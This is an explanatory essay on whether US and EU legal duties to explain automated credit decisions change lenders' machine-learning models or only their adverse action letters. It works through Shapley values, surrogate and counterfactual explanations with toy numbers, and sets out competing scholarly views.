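# Do explanation requirements on automated decisions change models, or only the explanations?

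## What the law requires and how automated decisions are explained

Explanation requirements are legal duties to tell a person or a regulator why an automated decision was made. The oldest apply to consumer credit. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before many of them used machine learning to score applicants. The European Union introduced similar duties in data protection law and has since added others for lending and artificial intelligence.

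In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a credit card, and the lender's software runs her credit report through a model that scores how likely she is to default. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed with a group of banks, gives the example of a lender that automatically approves scores of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and reviews the rest more closely. Under those cutoffs, her score of 580 gets her rejected without anyone reading her application. A few days later she receives a letter giving two reasons: her card balances are too high for her limits, and her credit history is short.

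The duty to send that letter may have changed the model that refused her. Without that duty, the lender might have used different data or a more complicated model. Whether the letter gives the true reason is a separate question, because a lender might simplify its model because of the duty and still send inaccurate letters, or leave the model alone and explain it honestly.

### The American duties

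The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Congress added a right to reasons in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application, and anyone it turns down is entitled to the "specific reasons". The lender can either send the reasons unprompted or tell the applicant that she has sixty days to ask for them. The right covers any "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing account, and refusing to lend substantially the amount requested. Lawyers therefore call the letter an adverse action notice.

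The senators behind the 1976 amendment that created the duty to explain credit decisions expected it to change the decisions themselves. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reprints their statement that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions." The senators also expected refused applicants to learn what was wrong with their credit.

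Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary set out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, is responsible for both. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose all the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the few factors that counted most against the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe what the lender actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model and a loan officer then turns her down, the letter must give the officer's reasons, even if the model had considered the same facts.

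The law is fairly strict about the accuracy of an explanation but much less strict about its usefulness. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. If the lender refused her a credit card because of the age of her car, it must write "age of automobile" but need not explain why that matters.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second duty when a decision rests even partly on a consumer report. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of section 615(a), the lender must then disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's score. A fifth is allowed if the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's file was a key factor. The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers. Its key factors explain the score,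 while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, and under the CFPB's commentary a lender can't substitute one for the other. If the lender combines a bureau's score with its own model, the two lists can both be correct even if they differ.

The CFPB has changed its position a good deal on how these rules apply to machine learning. Its early blog post *Innovation spotlight* stressed the rules' flexibility and invited lenders to help settle some open problems. One was how to choose the principal reasons, since the commentary's example methods date from 1982. Another was whether explanation methods are accurate at all for deep learning and other complex models.

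The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was much stricter. It barred lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and it did not accept as a defence that a lender didn't understand its own model. A footnote addressed post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a complex model has made a decision. The CFPB wrote that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

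A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned against vague reasons. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender sincerely believes that profession matters because of income. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is likely not specific enough. The second example resembles a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

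The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), among 67 documents by the count of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025). NCLC is an advocacy group that wants lawyers to keep using the withdrawn texts, so it has reason to play down the loss, but its main point is hard to dispute. The statute, the regulation and the official commentary did not change, and the rule that reasons must be accurate comes from the commentary, which the circulars only quoted. The withdrawal did remove the explicit demand that lenders validate their post hoc explanations. It probably also removed much of the federal pressure to comply, since the CFPB gave its own reduced enforcement as one ground for the withdrawal.

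Regulation B changed in 2026, but the notice duty isn't among the three amendments listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The amendments took effect on 21 July. The largest removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group more than others. This affects notices indirectly, because a notice that names an odd factor is now less useful as a lead for this kind of discrimination claim. Two civil rights and community development groups sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

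States are adding their own requirements. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct it (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Seeing the data may not tell the customer which parts of it affected the decision.

### The European duties

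Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person's rights over a decision depend on whether it was automated, not on whether it was a refusal. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone facing such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit bureaus long answered people who invoked this right by saying that they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

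On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, would describe its scoring only in broad terms, keeping the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could give none because it didn't know how the score was produced. The Court also expressed doubts about the German provision on scoring, which led to Germany's new scoring law.

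The Court first explained what counts as "meaningful information" in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Handing over the formula isn't enough, because hardly anyone could follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to information case by case.

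Like the accuracy rule in the American commentary, the word "actually" in that ruling means that a plausible account of credit scoring in general is not enough.

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more direct route to an explanation. It has applied since 20 November 2026, through each member state's own legislation. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. These rights apply even if the processing isn't the sole basis of the decision, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. However, the consumer has to ask for the explanation, as an American applicant must when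 the lender hasn't sent its reasons unprompted.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This covers credit scoring because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms for the leasing industry.

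It is unclear when Article 86 applies. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the obligations for high-risk systems of this type to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact day as 2 December. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a credit model high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender can reasonably argue that the right does not yet cover any system. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide for an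 explanation. A refused borrower would do better to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

None of these rights requires a particular type of model. The withdrawn 2022 circular came closest, by forbidding models that the lender could not explain. How many models that rules out depends on what the available explanation methods can do.

### How the reasons come out of the model

A decision is easy to explain when the model is interpretable, meaning simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. The classic example in lending is the scorecard. Each factor earns the applicant some points, and the lender compares the total with a cutoff.

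The 1982 methods fit scorecards well. In one of them, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the refused woman got 20 points for her card balances, where those people averaged 55, and 30 for length of credit history, where they averaged 40. Her gaps are 35 and 10, so the letter lists balances first. The commentary also allows the lender to compare her with all applicants instead, which can change the order of the reasons.

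Now suppose the model is a large collection of decision trees or a neural network. No factor has a fixed number of points, because the effect of high balances may depend on how long her history is. For example, a simple model might predict a 10% risk of default for someone with neither high balances (A) nor a short history (B). A alone raises the predicted risk to 14%, B alone raises it to 12%, and both together raise it to 20%.

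The applicant's risk is ten points above the baseline, and the lender needs to know how much each input contributed. Input A alone adds four points and input B alone adds two. The other four come from the combination of A and B. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, splits all ten points between A and B by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes.

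| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B first, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

So A gets six points of the blame and B gets four, and together they account for all ten. For a model with a set N of n inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

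where v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are "present". The bracket is what input i adds to that set, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly that set comes before it.

The formula has two practical problems. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so for most models the software must either estimate the values or exploit some special structure in the model. A credit model also generally can't run with an input missing. To compute "A alone", the software has to replace B with something, usually values from a reference group of other applicants, so the answer depends partly on who those applicants are.

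Even an exact Shapley value drops information. The interaction was worth four points, and the method gave two to each input. A letter listing "balances" first and "length of history" second would rank them fairly, but the applicant couldn't learn from it that her balances hurt twice as much because her history was short.

An analyst can instead fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's predictions and explain the simple model. Some surrogates approximate the complex model across all applicants, while others do so only for cases similar to one applicant's. LIME, a widely used tool, builds the second kind by making many slightly altered copies of that person's application, running them through the complex model, and fitting a simple formula to the results.

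In the toy case, the best-fitting additive formula (by least squares, with the four cases counting equally) starts at 9%, adds six points for A and adds four for B. These additions match the Shapley figures. But the formula predicts 9, 15, 13 and 19% where the real model gives 10, 14, 12 and 20%, so it is off by one point in every case. With a cutoff at 14.5%, it would refuse an applicant with A alone, whom the real model would accept. The surrogate's workings are clear, but they differ from the real model's, which is the problem the CFPB raised in its footnote.

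Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without measuring how much each factor contributed. The EU Court had roughly this in mind in the Austrian case. The analyst only has to rerun the model with altered inputs, not examine its internals. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 13%. Clearing her balances would bring the applicant down to 12% and get her the card, while a longer history would bring her only to 14%. If the cutoff were 15%, either change would be enough by itself. The lender could then truthfully tell her that she would have got the card with a longer history, although her history contributed less to the refusal than her balances did. A counterfactual can therefore be correct without naming the main driver, which makes it an awkward fit for an American notice.

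Whichever of these methods they use, lenders then translate the results into standard phrases, or reason codes, with each model input assigned to one phrase. When a model has hundreds of inputs and the list has only a few dozen phrases, quite different facts about an applicant can be reported in the same words.

### Changed models, honest mistakes and gaming

Go back to the CFPB's example of the applicant whose profession counted against her, and suppose that her letter gives "insufficient projected income".

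The duty may have had an effect before any such letter went out. Another lender, knowing that it would have to print "your profession" on thousands of refusals, might take profession out of its model before launch. It might also choose an interpretable model, or add monotonic constraints, which ensure that increasing an input can only raise the score or only lower it. Each of these choices changes the model, but no individual letter can reveal that, however accurate it is. Detecting the change requires comparing the models that lenders build under the duty with the ones they would have built without it.

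The lender that did send the letter may have got it wrong without meaning to mislead her. Someone may have assigned the profession input to the income code years ago because the two seemed related. Or the explanation method may have wrongly estimated how much profession and income, which tend to be correlated, each contributed to the decision.

Alternatively, the lender may have gamed the explanation requirement, meaning that it shaped or selected an explanation that satisfies the duty but misrepresents what drove the decision. Its staff may have known that profession drove the refusal and cited income because fewer people would complain, or they may have tried several explanation methods and kept the one with the most comfortable answers.

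A letter that gives the wrong reasons by mistake can be word for word the same as one that gives them deliberately. A test can show that the letter is unfaithful to the model, but proving intent takes further evidence about what the lender knew and which alternatives it had. On the CFPB's 2022 reading, the distinction would do little to help the lender, because not understanding its own model was no excuse. The distinction matters a lot for the remedy, since better explanation tools would reduce honest mistakes but wouldn't stop a lender who prefers to give the wrong reasons.

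Some cases are hard to classify as a change to the model or only to the explanation. A lender might replace profession in its model with a pattern of bank deposits that closely tracks profession but sounds more acceptable in a letter to applicants. The model would have changed, and the letters would be accurate because the model does score deposits, but a nurse or taxi driver whom the old model refused might still be refused.

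## Three views of what explanation duties do

People who study explanation duties disagree about how often lenders would behave like the one that swapped profession for bank deposits. Some expect the duties to improve models, because lenders will drop inputs they would not want to name in a letter. Others expect lenders to keep the models they like and find acceptable things to say about them. A third group thinks regulators should worry less about reasons and test the decisions themselves. Regulators may also enforce the duties so weakly that lenders hardly respond.

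Few writers belong wholly to one camp. The best-known attack on post hoc explanations, for example, doubles as an argument for testing decisions directly.

### Duties as a discipline on lenders

A lender must by law tell each person it refuses which factors counted most against them, and a vague or false answer is illegal. Any input to a new model might therefore be named in a letter to someone who could complain, sue or call a journalist. Some inputs would be hard to defend in such a letter, and some models are so complicated that the lender couldn't say which input mattered. If models without these problems predict about as well, and the lender has no easier way to satisfy the law, it will drop those inputs and avoid those models.

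In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB tried to close off the easier ways to comply. It rejected complexity as an excuse and said lenders could not hide awkward inputs behind respectable labels. On that reading, a lender using a model it couldn't explain would break the law as soon as it refused someone. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circulars, so the argument now has to rest on the underlying rules, which still require accurate reasons.

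Rudin is a prominent advocate in computer science of the claim that defensible models predict about as well as complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as the balances and late payments in a credit file. She argued that if a complex model finds a useful pattern in such data, a well-built simple model can often find it too. Analysts who can read their model also notice and correct errors in the data, so the next version may be more accurate than a black box would have been, a benefit that comparisons of algorithms on a fixed dataset don't measure.

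One of the formulas Rudin uses for training simple models helps to show what an explanation duty might do to a lender's choice:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here f is a candidate model from the family $\mathcal{F}$. The first term is the share of the n past cases that f gets wrong, and the size of f is the number of conditions it contains. The constant λ is the increase in error rate the modeller would accept to remove one condition. If an extra condition would correct 3 decisions in every 1,000, the modeller would keep it with λ at 0.001 but drop it with λ at 0.005. An explanation duty works like an increase in λ, because each extra condition is one more thing the lender may have to explain and defend. If Rudin is right about accuracy, the conditions that lenders drop added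 little accuracy.

Rudin argues that companies may not use simple models without a law, even when those models work well, because they can profit from secret models and often don't bear the consequences of errors. Simple models also take more expertise and computing effort to build well. Her main example comes from criminal justice, where the vendor of a risk score loses nothing if a typing error keeps someone in prison. The example applies only partly to lending, because a lender loses its own money when its model approves someone who defaults. Wrongly refusing a good customer, however, costs the lender only the profit on that loan.

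Rudin also objected that the GDPR requires only an explanation, without making clear whether it has to be accurate or complete. She wanted regulators to act on the models directly. Her stronger proposal would forbid companies from deploying a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rules address the choice of model itself, so they don't rely on lenders worrying about having to send awkward letters.

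She distrusts explanations because a surrogate model that is simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere, and the people who receive the explanations can't tell which ones are wrong. If the surrogate reproduced the black box perfectly, the lender could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate can even match the predictions while using different inputs. In her example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race, and a surrogate that imitates it produces the explanation that someone is high-risk "because they are black."

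This argument is weaker when applied to letters to applicants, because a letter explains one refusal and doesn't need to reproduce the whole model. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, can therefore be perfectly accurate. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the people affected may know relevant things that aren't in the database. An explanation can be inadequate for these reasons and still be true.

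### Duties as a source of acceptable stories

A lender that doesn't want to give the explanation its model would require may find it easier to choose a different explanation than to rebuild the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make this argument most fully in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining and the person asking want different things. Their standard adversarial case is a refused loan, where the applicant may want grounds to contest the decision that the bank would rather not give her.

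Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, only various reasonable ways of summarising what it did. This does little harm in the cooperative case, where everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, but the bank wants the safest one. The bank also picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself. Because each choice is defensible, an outsider can't show that the bank should have chosen differently. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a bank can find an explanation that suits it and that nobody can effectively contest.

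In the toy model of default risk, the lender can compare the applicant with different people and get a different main reason for its letter, without changing the model or making an error. She had high balances, a short history and a 20% risk. When the lender compared her with people who had neither problem, her balances got six of the ten points of blame. If the lender instead compares her with its typical customers, who have high balances but long histories, and so a 14% risk, her balances get no blame because they match theirs. Her history gets all six points between 14% and 20%, and the letter leads with it.

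The lender could also alter the model in a place where it affects no decisions. Suppose that none of its real applicants combines a short history with low balances. It could then raise the prediction for such a person from 12% to 18% and still refuse exactly the same people. But the Shapley calculation uses that prediction. Even with the original reference group, balances now get three points and history gets seven:

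| Order | Balances add | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Balances first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| History first | 20 − 18 = 2 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| Average | 3 | 7 |

Ordinary decisions about software and training can shift a lender's explanations without the lender planning it, and someone who likes the result has no reason to look further. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner with the source code could rule out badly implemented methods and some deliberate tricks. The examiner would still struggle to argue that the lender should have trained one accurate model rather than another.

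Regulators could reduce this freedom. The American commentary reduces it slightly by suggesting particular comparison groups, though a lender can still choose between them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) goes further by translating the AI Act's requirements into conditions on a method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranking explanation methods by their potential to comply. If a regulator adopted such a ranking, lenders could no longer choose freely among methods, but they would still control the model and perhaps the reference group.

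One ranking might not serve every legal purpose either. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements for explanation methods from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. A method that helps a company's directors supervise a model may not suit a customer who wants to challenge one of its decisions.

The premise of opposing interests is also a little too strong for lending. A bank may hope that an applicant will pay down her debts and come back, so it can benefit from telling her the truth. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that people have more reason to explain honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. That gives a bank some reason to be honest about her balances, but much less reason to be honest about a factor that she can't change or would take to a lawyer.

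Other critics doubt that even honest explanations help much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy" similar to the problem with online consent. Privacy law relies on people reading policies before they click "agree", but hardly anyone does, so consent mostly legitimises what the company wanted to do. Edwards and Veale expected explanation rights to fail for a similar reason, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), called the result an "illusion of remedy".

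Edwards and Veale also point out that people harmed by algorithms often don't want an explanation. Mario Costeja González, who won the European case that established the right to be forgotten, wanted Google to stop linking his name to an old debt and showed no interest in how it ranked pages. An individual right is also poorly suited to group harms, since one person's explanation won't show that a model treats a whole neighbourhood badly. They accept that an explanation could help someone overturn an automated refusal of credit, so their argument is weaker for lending than for many other uses.

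Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes a related case about European credit scoring. He argues that explanation methods arose to meet developers' needs, while consumers need knowledge they can act on to protect their interests. The raw output of those methods, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, doesn't give them that knowledge. If either is enough to satisfy a duty to explain, he calls that duty a "regulatory fiction", because the company complies formally without helping the consumer. Even an accurate list of weights would be a fiction in this sense if the applicant couldn't act on it.

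Górski's remedy is to add a legal justification. He argues that we ask a judge for the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them, not which neurons fired while she was deciding, and that a bank should give a refused customer the same kind of justification.

Górski doesn't fully deal with the risk that a bank's justification could differ from how its model reached the decision. A judge's written reasons may also differ from whatever first inclined her towards a verdict, but we tolerate that because a higher court can check whether the reasons support the result. A bank could refuse someone for her profession and then write a persuasive letter about income. Such a letter would violate the accuracy rule in the American commentary, and probably conflict with the EU Court's Austrian ruling too. Górski's justification would therefore have to accompany a faithful explanation,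 as he seems to intend, and all the difficulties of finding a faithful explanation would remain.

### Testing decisions instead of reasons

To check whether a lender's letters are accurate, a regulator has to submit applications to the model and compare its decisions with the reasons given. Bordt and colleagues observe that a regulator with that much access no longer needs the letters. It can test the model for any suspected problem, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's profession. The regulator can design these tests to find discrimination, which the lender has no incentive to reveal in its explanations.

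The broader argument for testing outcomes is that credit regulation exists to prevent bad decisions, such as discriminatory refusals. Tests, which the examiner controls, give more direct evidence about those decisions than reasons supplied by the lender. Rules that push lenders towards simple models may also make decisions less accurate, and disclosure rules may expose trade secrets. On this view, regulators should set standards for the decisions and let lenders build whatever models meet them.

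Lawyers have made similar arguments for years. Edwards and Veale cite work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who hold that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that auditors can work from a system's inputs and outputs. They compare this with hiring a solicitor to buy a house. Few clients follow the legal work, but they can rely on the solicitor's degree, professional body and insurance. Edwards and Veale would like regulators and campaign groups to review whole systems for accuracy and bias, and mention the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's proposal for "an FDA for algorithms", modelled on the American drug regulator. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice of their use, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

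Businesses have further reasons to prefer lighter rules. A company that has paid to develop a model wants to keep competitors from copying it, and it may fear that applicants who learn the reasons for its decisions will manipulate their scores. Even critics of black boxes grant that strict rules could do harm. Rudin admits that if her proposed ban were applied too broadly, it could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning might help. Bordt and colleagues warn that excluding black boxes from every high-risk use might hold back innovation in areas such as healthcare.

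The fear that people will manipulate their scores is less convincing. Rudin replies that whatever raises a credit score should also make someone more creditworthy, so attempts to improve scores should do little harm to a good scoring system. That holds for card balances, since paying them off improves a borrower's finances, but not for a model that penalises visits to pawn shops, because a customer who learns about the penalty can pay there in cash. Disclosure would make that input less useful, and a lender might drop it, in which case the duty to explain would have changed the model.

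Testing outcomes also requires someone to decide what a good outcome is. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group, 700 would repay, and the lender approves 560 of them plus 40 who would default. In the second, 500 would repay, and the lender approves 400 of them plus 50 who would default. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the lender fails a test of demographic parity, which compares those rates. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The lender passes that test because it approves 80% of them in both groups. A real examiner would lack some of these numbers, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

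So the regulator would have discretion too, though its interests differ from the lender's. In the United States it would have less law to apply, now that Regulation B no longer contains the effects test for neutral-looking practices. Audits also can't replace letters for everyone. A woman whose credit file contains someone else's unpaid debt needs to know that the debt counted against her, and a lender could pass every group-level test without her finding out.

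### The possibility that little changes

All three positions assume that lenders take explanation duties seriously enough for the details to matter, but lenders may not. Suppose replacing a model would cost a lender $2 million, and keeping it carries a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500,000, so a lender interested only in profit keeps the model. It will still send letters, since a standard letter costs almost nothing, but it has little reason to check them carefully.

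European data protection law offers some support for this pessimism. Edwards and Veale quote the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, who described the predecessor to the GDPR's Article 22 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented". Bordt and colleagues add that low enforcement of the GDPR in general weakens explanation rights. In the United States, the CFPB cited its own reduced enforcement as one reason for withdrawing its circulars. Lenders also benefit when consumers have to request an explanation, because some never do.

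A clear rule can affect behaviour even if regulators rarely punish violations. A bank's compliance staff may follow it anyway, and a new lender may copy the bank's practices.

A lender might also use a simple model for reasons other than the law. Górski notes that financial institutions often favour models that their staff find easy to work with. A lender persuaded by Rudin's case for interpretable models would adopt one without any legal pressure. A bank that uses a scorecard might therefore be obeying the law, saving itself trouble or continuing a decades-old practice.

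### Where the predictions differ

The three views disagree about whether models change, what is lost by making models simpler, whether stated reasons are faithful, and whether outsiders can detect concealment. Not every writer addresses all four questions explicitly, so some of these predictions are inferred from what must be true for their arguments to hold.

| Question | If duties discipline lenders | If duties produce acceptable stories | If regulators should test outcomes | If enforcement is too weak |
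|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do lenders change their models? | Yes. They drop inputs and methods they can't defend. | Seldom. They change the explanation, or swap an awkward input for a close substitute. | Sometimes, without making decisions reliably fairer. | No more than they would have done anyway. |
| What does simplicity cost? | Little accuracy, at least on ordinary credit data. | Enough to make a convenient explanation cheaper than a new model. | Enough that some good borrowers lose access to credit. | It hardly matters, because the duty doesn't make lenders pay it. |
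| Are stated reasons faithful? | Mostly, because lenders choose models they can explain. | Often not, and the errors favour comfortable reasons. | Not reliably, and faithful reasons can still miss unfair patterns. | Often not, through carelessness, with errors in no particular direction. |
| Can outsiders catch concealment? | Yes, especially when the model is interpretable. | Rarely, because the lender can choose among defensible explanations. | Not from letters, but tests can catch harmful decisions. | Perhaps, but few people look. |

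To tell discipline from weak enforcement, researchers need to compare lenders who face the duty with similar lenders who don't, or the same lenders before and after a rule change. Finding that lenders use simple models isn't enough. It also matters how a model changed. If a lender dropped profession and accepted somewhat worse predictions, that would be good evidence of discipline. Replacing profession with deposits that closely track it would fit the second view better, even though the model had changed.

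The accuracy lost by using a simpler model affects nearly everything else. If the loss is close to zero, Rudin's ban would sacrifice very little, and lenders would gain little by defending a complex model with doubtful explanations. If the loss is large, a duty to explain puts more pressure on lenders to mislead, and the case for leaving models alone and auditing decisions is stronger. The economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess have since modelled this choice formally. A large loss wouldn't settle what regulators should do, because people may reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in return for decisions they can challenge.

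Letters that misstate the reasons for a decision are evidence against the first view, but they don't by themselves support the second, because the errors may be careless. A lender that assigns reason codes carelessly should sometimes report a harmless factor as an embarrassing one. If the errors nearly always go the other way, such as citing income when the real factor was profession, carelessness is a poor explanation.

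Concealment is the hardest of the four to study, partly because the word covers different acts. A lender might cite income when its model never used income, and anyone able to query the model could discover this by changing the income figure and seeing that the output stays the same. It might also engage in fairwashing, which means giving an unfair model an explanation that makes it look fair. Or it might run several reputable explanation methods and send the result that suits it best. Every statement in the letter could then be accurate, so an auditor would need to know which other explanations the lender had seen and rejected.

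## Whether lenders build different models because they must explain them

American banks began using machine learning to detect fraud several decades ago, but they have been slower to let it decide who gets credit. A bank must send a customer an adverse action notice when it refuses her a card, but normally not when it blocks a suspicious card payment. This duty to explain may have made lenders cautious, but fraud was also an easier place to start, because a bank learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent and may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. FinRegLab attributes the delay to both regulatory and technical considerations.

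FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes in some detail where explanation enters the design of a credit model. It draws on the experience of large banks that build their own models, but does not report how many banks follow each practice it describes.

### Design choices that make reasons easier to give

Many machine learning models for credit consist of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. The popular XGBoost algorithm builds the trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. To keep such a model explainable, a lender can limit the depth of the trees, which is the number of tests a tree can apply in a row. Each test checks one input, so the limit is also the largest number of inputs that a sequence of tests can combine. Thirty inputs form 435 possible pairs but 593,775 possible groups of six, so raising the limit from two to six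 greatly increases the number of combinations a reviewer may have to understand.

At a depth of one, each tree uses only one input, so the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. In the earlier toy example, such a model would miss the extra risk from having both high balances and a short history. Its best fit would be the additive formula used there as a surrogate, which was off by one percentage point in every case. If a lender made its decisions with that formula instead of using it only to explain a more complex model, its explanations would be exactly right, but the small errors that had been in the explanations would now be in the decisions.

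Neural networks combine inputs into intermediate quantities called latent features, then combine those features. Lenders can limit the number of layers and the number of inputs that feed each latent feature. Some lenders and credit score vendors have policies that severely cap complexity. Others try several limits during development and measure how each affects accuracy and explainability. A lender may also require every relationship in the model to be linear and monotonic unless there is a strong and intuitive exception in the data. According to FinRegLab, most lenders combine limits like these with post hoc explanation tools, though the balance between the two varies widely.

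Lenders also choose inputs partly for how well they can explain them. They consider whether an input is easy to define and whether its relation to risk makes intuitive sense, along with how much it improves predictions. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports an officer of one creditor saying that developers choosing a variable have to ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on". Supporters of explanation duties hope for this kind of discipline, but this is one officer's account of one company.

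The number of inputs matters because a letter has room for only four or so reasons. In an example from FinRegLab, the four inputs that hurt an applicant most are all counts of missed bank-card or store-card payments over 30 or 90 days. A letter listing those four would give much the same reason four times and leave out her recent bankruptcy. The lender could remove some of the overlapping inputs from the model, or it could keep the model unchanged, add up the four contributions (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) and report a single reason worth 0.7, which makes room for the bankruptcy. Many lenders group reasons in this or a similar way. Grouping is cheaper than rebuilding a model, and in this case it makes the letter more informative.

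Some lenders also avoid compound inputs such as the debt-to-income ratio. If a letter cites the ratio as the reason for a denial, the applicant can't tell whether she owes too much or earns too little. She may not know where to look for a mistake either, because the debt figure may come from a credit bureau and the income figure from tax records or bank statements. A lender that feeds debt and income into the model separately can report whichever hurt her more. The model probably loses little accuracy, since a decision tree that splits first on income and then on debt can approximate the ratio.

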